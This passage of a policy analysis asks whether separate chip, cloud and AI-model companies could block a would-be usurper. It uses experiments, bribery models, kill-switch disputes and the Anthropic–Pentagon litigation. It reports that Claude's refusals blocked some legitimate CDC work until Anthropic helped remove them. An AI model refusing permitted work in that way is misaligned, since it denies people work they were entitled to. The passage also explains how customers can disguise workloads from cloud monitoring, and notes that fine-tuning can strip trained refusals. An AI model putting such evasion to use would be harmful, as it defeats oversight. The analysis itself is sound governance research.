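| Random length, 8 rounds on average | 87.9% | 53.2% | 9.5% | 26.9% |

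Messages reduced wrongdoing in every row, by between 17 and 35 percentage points, which is a large effect for a single letter that commits nobody to anything. But the ruler still wronged somebody more than half the time in three of the four conditions with messages. Results also varied widely between sessions. In the 50-round game with messages, the ruler wronged somebody in 10% of rounds in one session and 94% in another.

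Who sent the message also mattered a great deal. When the counts that Cason and Mui report for all four conditions are added together, both responders resisted in 59% of cases when both had announced that they would, 19% when only the beneficiary had, and 2% when only the victim had. Everybody expects the victim to object, so the victim's message contains little information. The beneficiary's message is more informative because it indicates whether the person the ruler is paying to stay quiet will give up the payment. Beneficiaries announced that they would in about a third of cases. To explain why, Cason and Mui suppose that some people dislike the ruler's conduct enough to pay to stop it. If companies are similar, a public protest from the developer that has just lost its contract will achieve little by itself, but a statement from the rival about to receive the contract could achieve a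 lot.

Such a rival takes a risk, because rulers in the laboratory retaliated. Cason and Mui looked at eight-round games in which the ruler wronged someone in nearly every round. In nine of these games, only the beneficiary resisted in the first round, and the ruler made that person the next victim in eight. In another 13, both players resisted, and the ruler targeted the beneficiary in 10.

To find out how much this threat mattered, Cason and Mui ran a version without messages and shuffled the responders' labels every round, so the ruler could not tell who had resisted before. Beneficiaries then resisted 30.2% of the time instead of 12.8%, and joint resistance rose from 8.4% to 24.8%. In games of the same length, hiding who had resisted increased resistance more than messages did. AI companies can't copy this directly, because a government always knows which company turned it down. The closest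 they could come would be a single joint reply that does not reveal which of them was willing to supply.

Privacy matters for the messages too. When rulers in the 2007 experiment could read the responders' messages, the responders wrote different things and the rulers used the messages to choose their victims. A head of state who can read executives' email has the same advantage.

People can coordinate without communicating if they all know in advance what they will refuse. Dragu and Polborn (2013), in *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law*, argue that human rights laws can help officials coordinate in this way when a government orders them to commit abuses. If the limits are clear, and each official knows that the others know them, each can expect the others to refuse. Rival AI companies could use a published limit in the same way, although anyone disguising a power grab would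 try not to cross it openly.

Rulers also learned to pay off one responder instead of wronging both. When they wronged both in the first ten rounds, both resisted 69% of the time. In later rounds, 95.5% of the wrongs involved paying one responder to stay quiet. This suggests that a usurper would be making a mistake by threatening every cloud company at once, and that the companies should worry more about a usurper who favours one of them.

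Companies are groups rather than individual students, but *Individual versus Group Play in the Repeated Coordinated Resistance Game* (Cason and Mui, 2015) found the same rates of wrongdoing and resistance when every player was a group. A more serious difference is the experiments' low stakes. Participants in the 2012 study typically earned 25 to 60 US or Australian dollars, and the worst a ruler could do to them was reduce that sum.

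### Bribes that the usurper never has to pay

The ruler in Weingast's model has to share the gains. But *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2007) showed that an outsider can sometimes control a group's decision for almost nothing by offering to pay extra only for votes that turn out to be decisive.

In an example from Dal Bó's 2004 draft, three neighbours jointly own a green area. A developer wants to buy it cheaply and cover it with houses, which would leave all three worse off. The sale needs two of the three votes. The developer promises each neighbour a penny for voting yes, plus full compensation for the loss if that neighbour's vote decides the outcome. If the other two vote the same way, a neighbour's own vote changes nothing, so voting yes gains a penny. If the other two split, a yes vote causes the sale but brings full compensation and the penny. Voting yes is therefore better in every case,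 and all three do it. Because no single vote was decisive, the developer owes no compensation and gets the land for three pennies.

The trick also works on two cloud companies when the usurper needs only one of them. Let L be what each company loses if the usurper succeeds, and let e be a small fee. The table shows what one of the companies gets.

| This company's choice | The other refuses | The other supplies |
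|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0 | −L |
| Supply, with no bribe on offer | −L | −L |
| Supply, for the fee e plus L if it is the only supplier | e | −L + e |

A company never gains by supplying without the bribe, but with the bribe it is always better off supplying, by exactly e. Both companies therefore supply, and because neither is the only supplier, the usurper pays 2e in total. Each company loses L and receives a token fee of e.

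Dal Bó found that the trick works for any voting rule short of unanimity. Under unanimity every yes vote is decisive, so the outsider must compensate every voter in full. A sole supplier is in the same position. If each of the three layers has one supplier, the usurper must compensate all three companies in full, at a cost of 3L. With one chip company, three clouds and three developers, only the chip company must be compensated in full, so the total cost is about L. With three rivals in every layer, the usurper pays only nine small fees.

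So this tactic works against interchangeable providers but not against sole suppliers. It works just as well against three integrated rivals, so structural separation neither causes the weakness nor cures it. Splitting a single integrated company also doesn't necessarily raise the amount a usurper must pay. If the company would lose as much from a coup as its three parts would lose in total, the usurper must pay 3L whether or not it is split.

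Dal Bó assumes that the voters believe the promise of compensation. A developer who will need other committees' votes in later years has a reason to keep it, to protect their reputation. But a coup happens once, and no court will enforce a promise against a ruler who controls the courts, so a company that suspects it may be the only supplier should doubt that it will be compensated. A company that is sure some rival will supply anyway doesn't need to believe the promise, because the fee alone is enough to persuade it.

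The outsider must also be able to base one voter's payment on how the others vote. Dal Bó finds that with simpler offers, such as a fixed price for a yes vote, the developer has to compensate two of the three neighbours in full. Similarly, in a layer of interchangeable providers, the usurper would have to compensate one company in full, as with a sole supplier, but could choose the company with the lowest price.

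Supplying a usurper may also hurt a company whether or not it changes the outcome, for example because staff resign or customers leave. Dal Bó includes such a cost and finds that capture is then no longer free. Suppose L is 10 and a company loses another 2 by being a supplier. The usurper can win over three rivals by paying each of them 2, for a total of 6, whereas a sole supplier would require 12. Raising the cost of being seen to supply a usurper is therefore one of the few ways to protect a competitive layer. Making contracts public helps if the public disapproves. If most customers support the president, supplying him makes a company more popular, and publicity makes capture cheaper.

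In Dal Bó's model, talk without commitment doesn't help, because each voter does better by taking the bribe whatever the others intend. Messages worked in Cason and Mui's study because some beneficiaries were willing to act against their own financial interest. Binding contracts would help even selfish companies. If the three rivals agreed in advance that any company that supplied a usurper would pay the other two a large sum, the usurper would have to cover that sum on top of the bribe.

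*Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* (Louis-Sidois and Musolff, 2019) reached a similar result with a simpler offer. In its model, the cheapest strategy is to offer small bribes publicly to a large majority, and each member accepts because the proposal looks certain to pass anyway. Committees are cheaper to buy when they are larger or when their members vote one after another. Buying a committee costs more when the voting rule requires a large majority and the members differ from one another. Competing providers that publicly sign with a government one after another closely resemble the committees that are cheap to buy.

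Real-world evidence for these models is indirect. Dal Bó suggests the trick may explain why some American interest groups obtain benefits worth around 10,000 times what they spend on politics. There are many other possible explanations, including that the spending figures omit much of what influences politicians.

### Splitting a regulator

In other settings, dividing an organisation makes capture harder. *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) models a company that knows more about its own costs than the government does. The government relies on regulators to learn those costs, and the company would like to pay them to keep quiet. A single regulator who learns everything can help the company a great deal by keeping quiet. If two regulators each learn one part, and neither knows what the other has found, each can help the company less, so the government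 can keep them honest with smaller rewards.

Laffont and Martimort's two regulators hold different pieces of information, so bribing one does not buy the other's silence. Dal Bó's developer needs any two of three interchangeable voters. The developer can also make its offer to one voter depend on what the others do, while Laffont and Martimort's company bargains with each regulator separately and cannot do this. Chips, cloud services and models are also different things, and bribing the cloud company does not secure the model. In this respect the result supports separation between layers that have one supplier each, but not between rivals within a layer.

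Its other assumptions fit a coup poorly. It assumes that an honest government designs the regulators' jobs and rewards them for reporting what they find, but in a seizure of power from inside the state, the government would be offering the bribes. It also assumes that regulators can be bribed but not threatened. And when information is divided, a regulator with half of the facts can still report that half, but a cloud company and a developer that each see half of a customer's project may both fail to recognise it as a coup, and so have no reason to refuse.

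### How easily must separate companies give in?

The case against separation depends on small companies yielding more often than a large one would, and we can calculate how much more often. In the earlier example, each company refuses with probability 0.3, independently of the others. Suppose the usurper then pressures those that refuse. A separate company yields with probability y, while an integrated company never yields, an assumption that favours integration. A separate company therefore refuses and keeps refusing with probability 0.3 × (1 − y).

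With one supplier in each of three layers, the chance of a block is

1 − [1 − 0.3 × (1 − y)]³.

A single integrated company that never yields blocks the usurper 30% of the time. Separate companies together do as well when y, the probability that each one yields, is about 0.63.

With three rivals in each layer, the chance is

1 − [1 − (0.3 × (1 − y))³]³,

and the comparison is with three integrated rivals, which block the usurper 2.7% of the time. The break-even point is now about 0.30. It is much lower because all three companies in a layer have to hold out, and one that yields undoes the refusals of the other two.

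The starting value of 0.3 makes little difference to these points unless refusal is common:

| Chance that a company refuses at first | Break-even y, one supplier per layer | Break-even y, three rivals per layer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| 0.3 | 0.63 | 0.30 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.25 |

They depend more on the assumption that integrated companies never yield. If an integrated company yields half the time, separation does worse only when separate companies yield more than 82% of the time if each layer has a sole supplier, or more than 65% if each layer has three rivals. Dal Bó's trick gives a reason to doubt that assumption for integrated rivals, since they are as easy to bribe as separate companies.

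Companies may also yield together, for example because the first surrender frightens the rest. If the separate companies all yield or all refuse, the break-even point for sole suppliers falls to 0.54, because the usurper no longer has to overcome them one by one. For three rivals in each layer, it rises to 0.66, because a single weak company can no longer make the others' refusals useless.

Nobody has measured y for AI companies. In Cason and Mui's 2012 study, victims gave in roughly 40% to 70% of the time. Those victims needed somebody else to resist with them, so they resemble companies with rivals more than sole suppliers. For companies with rivals, that whole range is above the break-even point of 0.30. Taken literally, this means separation would be harmful in a competitive market if integrated companies never yielded. But the harm would be small, because integrated rivals block the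 usurper only 2.7% of the time anyway. Yielding matters much more with sole suppliers, where the chance of a block ranges from 66% if they never yield to zero if they always do.

### Does size protect a company?

The belief that an integrated company would hold out rests mainly on its size, and the effect of size depends on what the usurper threatens. Size helps a company withstand the loss of government contracts and the expense of a lawsuit. Suppose a separate company earns 1 from government contracts and 9 from everybody else, while an integrated company earns 1 and 29. If the government can only cancel its contracts, the separate company loses 10% of its income and the integrated company loses about 3%. If each has to spend 2 on a lawsuit, the separate company spends 20% of its income and the integrated company about 7%.

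Now suppose the government can threaten the whole business, by withdrawing licences or barring other companies from dealing with it. The separate company stands to lose 10 and the integrated company 30. Whether the integrated company is more likely to refuse depends on what it would gain if the usurper failed. If that gain grows in proportion to the business, size makes no difference to the choice. But part of the gain may not grow at all, such as the value managers place on living in a free country. If the gain is worth 20 to either company, the separate one refuses and the integrated one complies. A large company also has more dealings with government, and each gives officials something they can delay, such as approval of a merger.

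Supporters of integration could reply that a government won't dare to destroy a company on which the whole economy depends. This is a fair point, but it applies to any company that is hard to replace, whatever its size. A sole chip supplier with a few thousand employees may be harder to replace than a huge integrated company with two similar rivals, and a usurper who shut that supplier down would get no more chips. The protection is weaker if the usurper needs only the chips already in the data centres, or can take over the factories and keep the staff at work.

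The head of a large integrated company is also no better protected from arrest or other personal threats than the head of a small one, and a usurper who frightens that one person may get chips, computing and a model together. If each of the three comes from a different sole supplier, the usurper has to frighten three people, and the second and third may already know what happened to the first. Knowing this could make them give in sooner, or give them time to warn the public and move their staff abroad.

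## Technical analysis: what each provider can withhold, and what can be taken from it

The arithmetic so far treats every refusal as immediate and complete. A real refusal takes away only what the customer still needs from the company. If a ministry sends its questions to a developer's own servers, the developer can cut it off this afternoon, but if the ministry bought its processors last year, the chip company can't take them back. The usual position in each layer is roughly this:

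| Provider | What it can stop | How soon the customer feels it | What the customer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip company | New chips, spare parts, software updates | Months to years | The chips it bought and the software on them |
| Cloud company | The account and the rented chips | Hours | Anything it has copied elsewhere |
| Developer that runs the model itself | Access to the model | Hours or less | The answers it already has |
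| Developer that has delivered a copy | Newer versions and technical help | When it next wants a better model | A working copy |

### Chips after the sale

Chips look like the easiest part of AI to withhold. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons. A seller can keep a physical object from a buyer, while data, algorithms and trained models are far easier to copy. Large installations are hard to hide because they need thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. Computing power is easy to measure. Finally, a few companies dominate the hardest steps of chip production.

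The first of these reasons applies at the moment of sale. Afterwards the buyer has the chips, and the chip company can apply only weak pressure by refusing to sell the next generation, replace broken parts or supply new software. Software that already runs a model will keep running it without updates. A usurper who stops getting updates loses fixes for newly discovered security holes, which may give opponents a way in, but this is a slow and uncertain veto.

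A remote shut-off would make the veto much stronger. Sastry and 18 co-authors list remote enforcement through hardware as a possible policy, along with physical limits on how many chips can work together and "multiparty control", in which several parties would have to approve a risky training run. They disagree among themselves about which of these would be desirable.

The idea became a political dispute in 2025. In May, a bipartisan group in the US Congress introduced the Chip Security Act. The bill would require chip makers to include technology to detect when chips are illegally moved abroad, and it left room for later measures such as remote kill switches, according to a news report reposted in Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips*. After the United States lifted its export restrictions on Nvidia's H20 chip, China's internet regulator summoned the company to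 explain whether the chip had a back door, according to PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor*.

Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., answered both governments that August in a post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, writing that the company's processors "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". The same processors work in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems, so a flaw in a hard-wired switch could affect all of them. Nvidia's example was the Clipper Chip, an American encryption chip of the 1990s with built-in government access (PC Perspective, *NVIDIA Says No To Backdoors In Their Hardware*, 2025). Nvidia does accept optional software like the kind that lets people wipe a lost phone remotely, because the owner can turn it off and the maker can repair its flaws.

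Nvidia has a commercial interest in opposing kill switches, since few foreign customers would buy a chip that Washington could switch off. Its security argument against them is still good. But the form of control it accepts is useless against a usurper, who would turn the software off. Location checks don't help much either. They might reveal that a foreign government has smuggled chips out of the country, but a president's chips would be at their recorded locations.

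A usurper who gained control of a hard-wired switch could also use it against newspapers, courts or a rival's data centres. Sharing control of the switch reduces this danger only if most of the keyholders are trustworthy. Suppose five organisations each hold a key, any three keys can switch off a chip, and each organisation independently defies the usurper with probability 0.3 and otherwise obeys. The usurper's opponents then collect three keys 16% of the time, and the usurper does so 84% of the time. If the switch needs all five keys, the usurper's chance falls to 17%, but the opponents' chance falls to 0.2%. The switch helps the opponents more than the usurper only when defiance is common. If the probability of defiance is 0.8, the opponents collect three keys 94% of the time and the usurper 6%.

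### What a cloud company can see

Cloud companies control the data center and the software that assigns chips to customers, so they can end a customer's access at any time. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist et al., 2024) rates this as highly feasible and notes that cloud companies already do it routinely. They can also limit access without ending it, by stopping one job or reducing the number of chips a customer may use.

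Blocking a particular model is harder. A cloud company normally can't look at its customers' code or data, so it can't tell which of a customer's jobs run the model it objects to, and it may have to close the whole account. If a ministry pays pensions from the same account that it uses to track protesters, closing the account will hurt pensioners, and the company will know this when it decides.

Heim and colleagues studied privacy policies and spoke to cloud companies to find out what they do know about their customers:

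| Information | Does the cloud company collect it? | Can a customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Names, addresses, payment details | Yes | Often, by giving false details |
| Number and type of chips, hours of use | Yes, for billing | Hardly or not at all |
| Electricity use, traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| How hard each chip and its memory are working | Some companies do | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
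| The customer's code and data | No | The company normally cannot look |

A company can probably tell from the data in the middle rows whether a customer is training a large model or running a finished one. Training in 2024 typically kept tens of thousands of chips busy at a steady rate, with a recognisable pattern of traffic between them and little to the outside world. In one set of more than 3,000 recorded jobs, software learned to tell ten designs of AI model apart with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues warn that the researchers ran most of those jobs themselves, so real customers would be more varied, and that even a 5% error rate may be too high. If a cloud company had 1,000 large customers and one was secretly training a model, a test that is right 95% of the time would probably catch that customer, but it would also flag about 50 innocent ones.

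Even a perfect test of this kind would not identify a coup. In a cloud company's usage records, a surveillance system and a popular chatbot both look like a large model answering many requests. The records show how much computing a customer uses and whether it is training a model, but not whose messages the model is processing. The company will usually learn the purpose from somebody else, as Microsoft did from press reports before it suspended services to an Israeli military unit in 2025.

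A customer who wants to hide can also divide the work among competing cloud companies, each of which might notice nothing unusual. Heim and colleagues compare this to criminals who split a large bank transfer to stay below the reporting limit. They want cloud companies to standardise and combine their reports so that these show the customer's total computing use.

An integrated company has an advantage here. When Google runs Gemini on its own cloud, it has both the hardware records and the requests people send to the model, so in principle its staff could combine them. A separate cloud company has only the hardware records, and the developer has only the requests. Each would have to tell the other what it suspects, and both have promised their customers confidentiality. The advantage disappears if the head of the integrated company is the usurper, because nobody outside the company has either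 kind of record.

Newer hardware may change what cloud companies can learn about their customers' work. In "confidential computing", the chip hides a customer's work even from the owner of the machine, but it can also produce proof of selected facts about that work. Heim and colleagues think that, with further development, a cloud company could require proof that a customer is running an approved model before providing service. If the company instead sold the secrecy without requiring proof, it would know even less than it does today.

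Heim and colleagues' proposal has a more basic difficulty as a defence against coups. Cloud companies would help a government enforce its rules on AI developers by identifying customers, keeping records and reporting violations to officials. This could expose a plot by an AI company's head or a foreign group. But if the usurper runs the government, the reports go to the usurper, and they list everyone else with enough computing power to be a threat. Heim and colleagues acknowledge the risk of government overreach and want to limit the scheme to the largest users.

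Governments also keep some of their computing in data centres that have no connection to the public internet, where officials decide who may enter. A cloud company that built or operates such a centre probably cannot close an account from its headquarters. It would have to rely on the few employees who have security clearance and work on site, and the guards can escort them out. The company can still refuse to repair or expand the centre, which leaves it in much the same position as a chip company after a sale.

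### A model on the customer's own systems

Developers have the most control when they run the model themselves. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection. Anthropic trains the model to behave well, uses separate safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene, and requires customers to agree to a usage policy. If all of these fail, Anthropic can close the customer's account.

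A developer loses most of this control when it delivers a copy of its model. Anthropic's 2026 lawsuits against the Pentagon produced unusually detailed evidence of this, because the Pentagon had accused the company of seeking an "operational veto" over military operations. Anthropic (2026) denied having such power in its brief to the federal appeals court in Washington. It said that once the Pentagon has installed Claude on its secure systems, Anthropic cannot change the model, turn it off or see how people use it, and has "no back door or remote kill switch". Anthropic's engineers can work on an installed model only with the Pentagon's permission and under its supervision.

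Claude Gov, Anthropic's version of Claude for national security customers, has a monitor that gives each request a risk score, but the monitor cannot intervene and Anthropic cannot read the scores. Anthropic's usage policy banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that this ban was purely contractual, since Anthropic had no technical means to enforce it and couldn't directly see what the Pentagon was doing with the model.

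Anthropic had a strong reason to play down its control, since the accusation against it depended on that control. But the Pentagon, which runs the systems, had an equally strong reason to prove the opposite. On March 17, Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, warned in a declaration to the California court that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. In his next declaration there, a week later, he dropped this claim and discussed only the danger of updates. In a declaration in the appeals case, Michael listed ways he said Anthropic could still affect its models after delivery, which Anthropic said had no basis in fact. In August the US District Court for the Northern District of California treated it as undisputed that Anthropic has no access to installed models. By then government lawyers had written that such access was not the department's "true concern". The government's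 retreat makes Anthropic's account more credible, although the evidence covers only one developer and one kind of installation.

Through training, a developer keeps some control over a copy of its model even after handing it over. In September the appeals court ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the judges pointed to restrictions built into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. This is compatible with Anthropic's statement to the courts that it could not reach into an installed model, because the company had shaped the model's behaviour before handing it over. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as open in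 November.

An incident in 2025 gives a small indication of how well such refusals would hold against a usurper. The commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency. The refusals therefore blocked some legitimate government work until the developer helped to remove them, and a usurper could not count on that help.

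But somebody who can alter the weights doesn't need it. Developers routinely train a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, and the same technique can teach a model to stop refusing. Trained refusals are safest where the customer can use the model but cannot access the file containing its weights. Anthropic hands its models either to the Pentagon or to one of the Pentagon's main contractors. If a contractor holds the file, a usurper also needs the cooperation of that contractor, which could refuse.

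A developer also regains some influence whenever its customer wants a better model. To update Claude, Anthropic has to train a replacement model, which cloud companies and the Pentagon test before approving. Anthropic could decline to provide the replacement. It could also train the replacement to refuse more requests, but a customer who noticed this in testing would keep the old model.

The lawsuits also show why developers may not want a stronger veto. Anthropic defended itself by showing that it could not interfere, and offered to state in the contract that it had no veto over operations. A developer with a remote switch could not have made that defence. Nvidia reassures its customers by promising that it cannot turn off the chips it has sold. At both the chip and model layers, a company gains governments' trust by giving up a power it could use to stop an illegitimate government.

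### All three refuse on the same day

In the example of the president who has lost an election, suppose the government rents 40,000 processors from a cloud company and owns another 10,000 in a guarded data centre, where its own staff run the machines and it keeps a copy of a model's weights. Each running copy of the model needs eight processors, so the government can run 6,250 copies at once. The chip company, the cloud company and the model's developer then all refuse, on the same day, to keep serving the government.

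By Monday night, the president has lost the rented processors, which provided four fifths of the available computing power. The 1,250 copies of the model on the remaining machines keep running, because the weights do not wear out and the installed software still works. The main physical threat is then hardware failure. The table uses three assumed failure rates, with chips failing independently and no spares. A machine stops if one of its chips fails, unless technicians can move working chips from one machine to another.

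| Chips that fail in a year | Copies running after a week, no repairs | After a year, no repairs | After a year, technicians regroup the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,240 | 829 | 1,187 |
| 10% | 1,230 | 538 | 1,125 |
| 30% | 1,183 | 72 | 875 |

The chip company's and the developer's refusals have almost no effect in the first week. Even after a year, most of the copies are still running if the technicians keep making repairs. At the middle failure rate, a tenth of the chips have failed by then, which is enough to stop more than half of the machines if nobody repairs them. Whether the technicians work therefore matters more here than whether the failure rate is 5% or 10%. Some of them may be the chip company's own engineers, and the company could withdraw them. Fans, cables and power supplies also fail, which would make the results worse for the government, while a stock of spare parts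 would make them better.

Whether the remaining copies are enough depends on the task. If each copy could read the messages of 500 people (an invented figure), the government could watch 625,000 people after the cut-off, or 36,000 in the table's worst case. It could no longer watch the whole country, but it could still watch the opposition's leaders, the main newspapers and the senior judges. Training a new model would be harder because that stage needs the most computing. The president would be left with an ageing model while opponents could use newer ones.

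The president needs both parts of the stock, the weights and the chips, to keep the model running. A president who has only the weights has nothing to run them on by Monday night and must find another cloud. If the president has only the chips, the model stops when the developer closes access. The president could switch to a competitor's model, or to one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download, but switching could take months, which is a long time during a coup. The security association ASIS International reported that removing Claude from Pentagon systems would probably take at least three months, partly because operators would have to reorganise the data they feed into their models. The Pentagon gave its own offices 180 days to remove it.

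In the earlier arithmetic, three sole suppliers that each refused with probability 0.3 blocked the usurper 66% of the time. If the usurper already has the weights, they need only chips and a cloud, and the chance of blocking them falls to 51%. If they have enough chips in their own data centre but no weights, they need only the developer, and the chance falls to 30%. If they have both, the chance is zero, however many companies refuse. An ordinary government, or a future usurper inside it, can acquire both through routine contracts years before anybody has a reason to object.

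Refusals by separate companies are therefore most effective against a usurper who rents computing and AI models from them. This is one reason for governments to rent some of their computing, and for developers to run their models themselves where they can. But armed forces have good reason to want systems that work without a supplier, because a system that stops when the supplier's connection fails is dangerous in a war. Any technical design that lets a company cut off a usurper also lets it cut off a legitimate government.

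### When an attacker steals the weights

A thief who copies a model's weights can run the model without a contract with its developer. The developer still has its own copy, so it may not notice the theft. The developer can no longer stop the thief by refusing service, so only the companies that supply computing can. Chips are much harder to steal in large numbers than weights are to copy.

Heim and colleagues judge that a careful cloud company and a careful customer can together keep out most opportunistic attackers, but that their precautions are almost certainly inadequate against state-backed hacking groups. They cite work by Nevo and colleagues (2023) at RAND on protecting model weights, and they want a model's design, algorithms and training data protected as well. Those would help a thief build the next model instead of just running the current one.

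When the cloud company and the developer are separate, they divide the work of security. The cloud company guards the building, the machines and the network. The developer trains its employees, decides which files each of them can open, and protects its own data. A failure by either can undo the other's work. For example, the cloud company's protections don't help if a developer's employee gives away a password. An integrated company has the same tasks but can put one person in charge of all of them, and it doesn't need a contract to settle who should have closed a gap.

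Separation can also put copies of a model's weights in more hands. The weights have to be present wherever the model runs, so a developer that rents from four clouds may have copies with all four as well as on its own systems. If an attacker has a 5% chance of breaching each of these five places, independently of the others, the chance of stealing the weights from at least one is 23%. An integrated company's weights would be safer as long as its own chance of a breach was below 23%.

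When security is uneven, the weakest company can account for most of the risk. Suppose four of the five companies each have a 2% chance of a breach and the fifth has a 20% chance. If breaches are independent, the chance of at least one is 26%. Making the four strong companies perfectly secure lowers this only to 20%, while bringing the weak one up to their standard lowers it to under 10%. A developer that uses several clouds so that no single one can cut it off should therefore set the same security terms for all of them. Attackers may also be able to reuse a method that has worked once. If a breach of one company makes a breach of the next more likely, breaches will tend to happen together. The chance of at least one is then lower than these figures suggest, but a successful attack exposes more.

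The comparison reverses when the attacker needs something different from each company. If the attacker has a 5% chance of breaching each of a chip company, a cloud company and a developer, all three attacks succeed only once in 8,000 attempts. If one integrated company kept everything behind the same defences, the attacker would get all of it in one attempt in 20. This is the strongest security argument for separation, and it resembles the result for sole suppliers, where the usurper also needs every layer.

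In practice, the parts are seldom so separate. A cloud company that runs a developer's model has the chips and the weights in the same building, so a deep enough breach there could give an attacker access to both. Confidential computing could keep the weights unreadable to the cloud company and to anyone who breaks into its systems. Until cloud companies use it widely for the largest models, separate ownership protects the weights less than the industry's structure suggests.

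A foreign state that already has large data centres could run a stolen model itself, so every additional copy of the weights gives it another chance to steal them. A criminal group would still have to rent chips to run the model, and a cloud company that checks its large customers properly could turn it away.

Heim and colleagues point out that large cloud companies provide physical and network security that many of their customers could not achieve alone. A developer with a few hundred employees can rent the protection of a company with hundreds of thousands, so small companies are not always the weak point they are often assumed to be. Renting also concentrates risk, because the same cloud company often serves several developers, and one successful attack on it could expose the models of competing companies.

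## Legal analysis: what governments can force providers to do

A government can order a data centre's owner to serve it or penalise the owner for refusing, so it seldom needs to break in. The table lists the main tools that American law gives the executive branch for this. Most have ordinary uses, such as getting weapons delivered on time or keeping chips from a foreign army.

| Tool | Layers it reaches | What it does | Who can review it |
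|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act orders | All three, though untested on models | Compels service | Ordinary federal courts |
| Exclusion under 41 U.S.C. 4713 | All three | Punishes refusal | Only the federal appeals court in Washington |
| Exclusion under 10 U.S.C. 3252 | All three, in national security systems | Punishes refusal | Federal courts, with limits if the reasons are secret |
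| Surveillance directives | Clouds, and developers that handle messages | Compels help with data collection | A secret court |
| Sanctions | All three | Forbids service to a named party | Federal courts, which usually defer |
| Export licences | Chips, and clouds through their chips | Forbids sales without permission | Mainly the Commerce Department itself |

### Orders to supply

The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, is the broadest of these. Its central section, *Priority in contracts and orders* in the U.S. Code, lets the president require a company to put a defence contract ahead of all its other work, and impose such a contract on anyone the president finds capable of performing it. The president may also allocate materials, services and facilities on any conditions the president considers necessary for national defence.

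Agencies use the priority power routinely. *Summary of DPAS Requirements* (2025), by the American chip manufacturer SkyWater Technology, describes two ratings. A DO order takes priority over unrated orders, a DX order takes priority over both DO and unrated orders, and companies must accept rated orders. A company that receives a rated order must also place rated orders for whatever it needs to fill that order. Separate ownership of the chip, cloud and model layers therefore does not protect against these orders. If the government places one with a cloud company, the cloud company passes the priority on to its chip supplier, and the chip supplier breaks the same rules by refusing.

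The government's power to impose new work or new conditions is largely untested. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, shows that much would depend on what the government asked a developer for. If it wanted the existing model without the developer's contractual limits on use, it could argue that this is the same product on different terms, and the developer could answer that the limits are part of the product. The regulations let a company reject an order for something it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale, but the Commerce Department can override both exceptions. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favours the government.

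If the government wants the developer to retrain the model to stop refusing, the developer has a better case, since a retrained model looks like a new product. Rozenshtein cites James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, who argues that the act can't be used to make companies produce things they don't normally sell unless Congress clearly said so. The government could reply that the act's definition of services includes developing critical technology. A limit trained into a model therefore seems to have more legal protection than one that exists only in a contract.

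The priority power does not cover employment contracts, so a president can order a company to run a data centre but can't use this power to make its engineers stay. Wilfully disobeying an order carries a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a large company, but the prison term is a serious threat to its chief executive. A company that obeys is immune from damages claims by customers whose orders it delayed or dropped to comply.

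Rozenshtein expects a company that objects to comply under protest and ask for a temporary block, which courts can sometimes grant within days. The government has the service in the meantime. The threat alone may change a company's behaviour. Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) describes a February meeting at which officials threatened Anthropic with both this act and exclusion, though Lawfare reported that they had apparently dropped the threat to use the act by that Friday.

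*Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the act was due to expire in December 2026 unless Congress renewed it. Under the U.S. Code, the power to direct equipment and services towards domestic energy production would survive. That power could still affect data centres, which compete with power stations for transformers and turbines.

### Exclusion from government work

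Two statutes let agencies shut out a supplier that they consider a security risk. Under the broader one, 41 U.S.C. 4713, an agency may exclude a company from a purchase or a class of purchases, or refuse to approve it as a subcontractor, according to TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026). The law covers hardware, software and cloud services, so it can apply to chip, cloud and AI model companies. The agency must normally give the company 30 days' notice and a chance to respond. It must also have a joint recommendation from its chief acquisition and information officers, according to the U.S. Code's *Authorities relating to mitigating supply chain risks*, but it may act sooner if there is an "urgent national security interest".

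A company that objects has 60 days to petition the federal appeals court in Washington, and the U.S. Code allows no other legal challenge. The court can strike down an exclusion that is arbitrary, unconstitutional or outside the statute. The second law, 10 U.S.C. 3252, *Requirements for information relating to supply chain risk*, covers national security systems. An agency using it may also withhold its reasons, and if it does, the company can't bring a bid protest, the usual challenge to a procurement decision.

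Neither statute can make a company supply anything. A company willing to lose its government business can keep refusing. However, it may also lose business from contractors, because an exclusion covers the products they use in the affected government work. TechNet, which supported Anthropic in court with three other trade associations, describes contractors re-engineering their products because they could not tell how far the government's action reached. Some contractors might drop an excluded supplier altogether because that is cheaper than tracing where they use its products. The Pentagon invoked both statutes against Anthropic in 2026, and the company had more success in court against the second than against the first.

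Where several companies compete, the government can therefore exclude one that refuses and buy from another. If only one company can supply the chips the government needs, excluding that company won't secure them, but a priority order might.

### Yahoo's secret case

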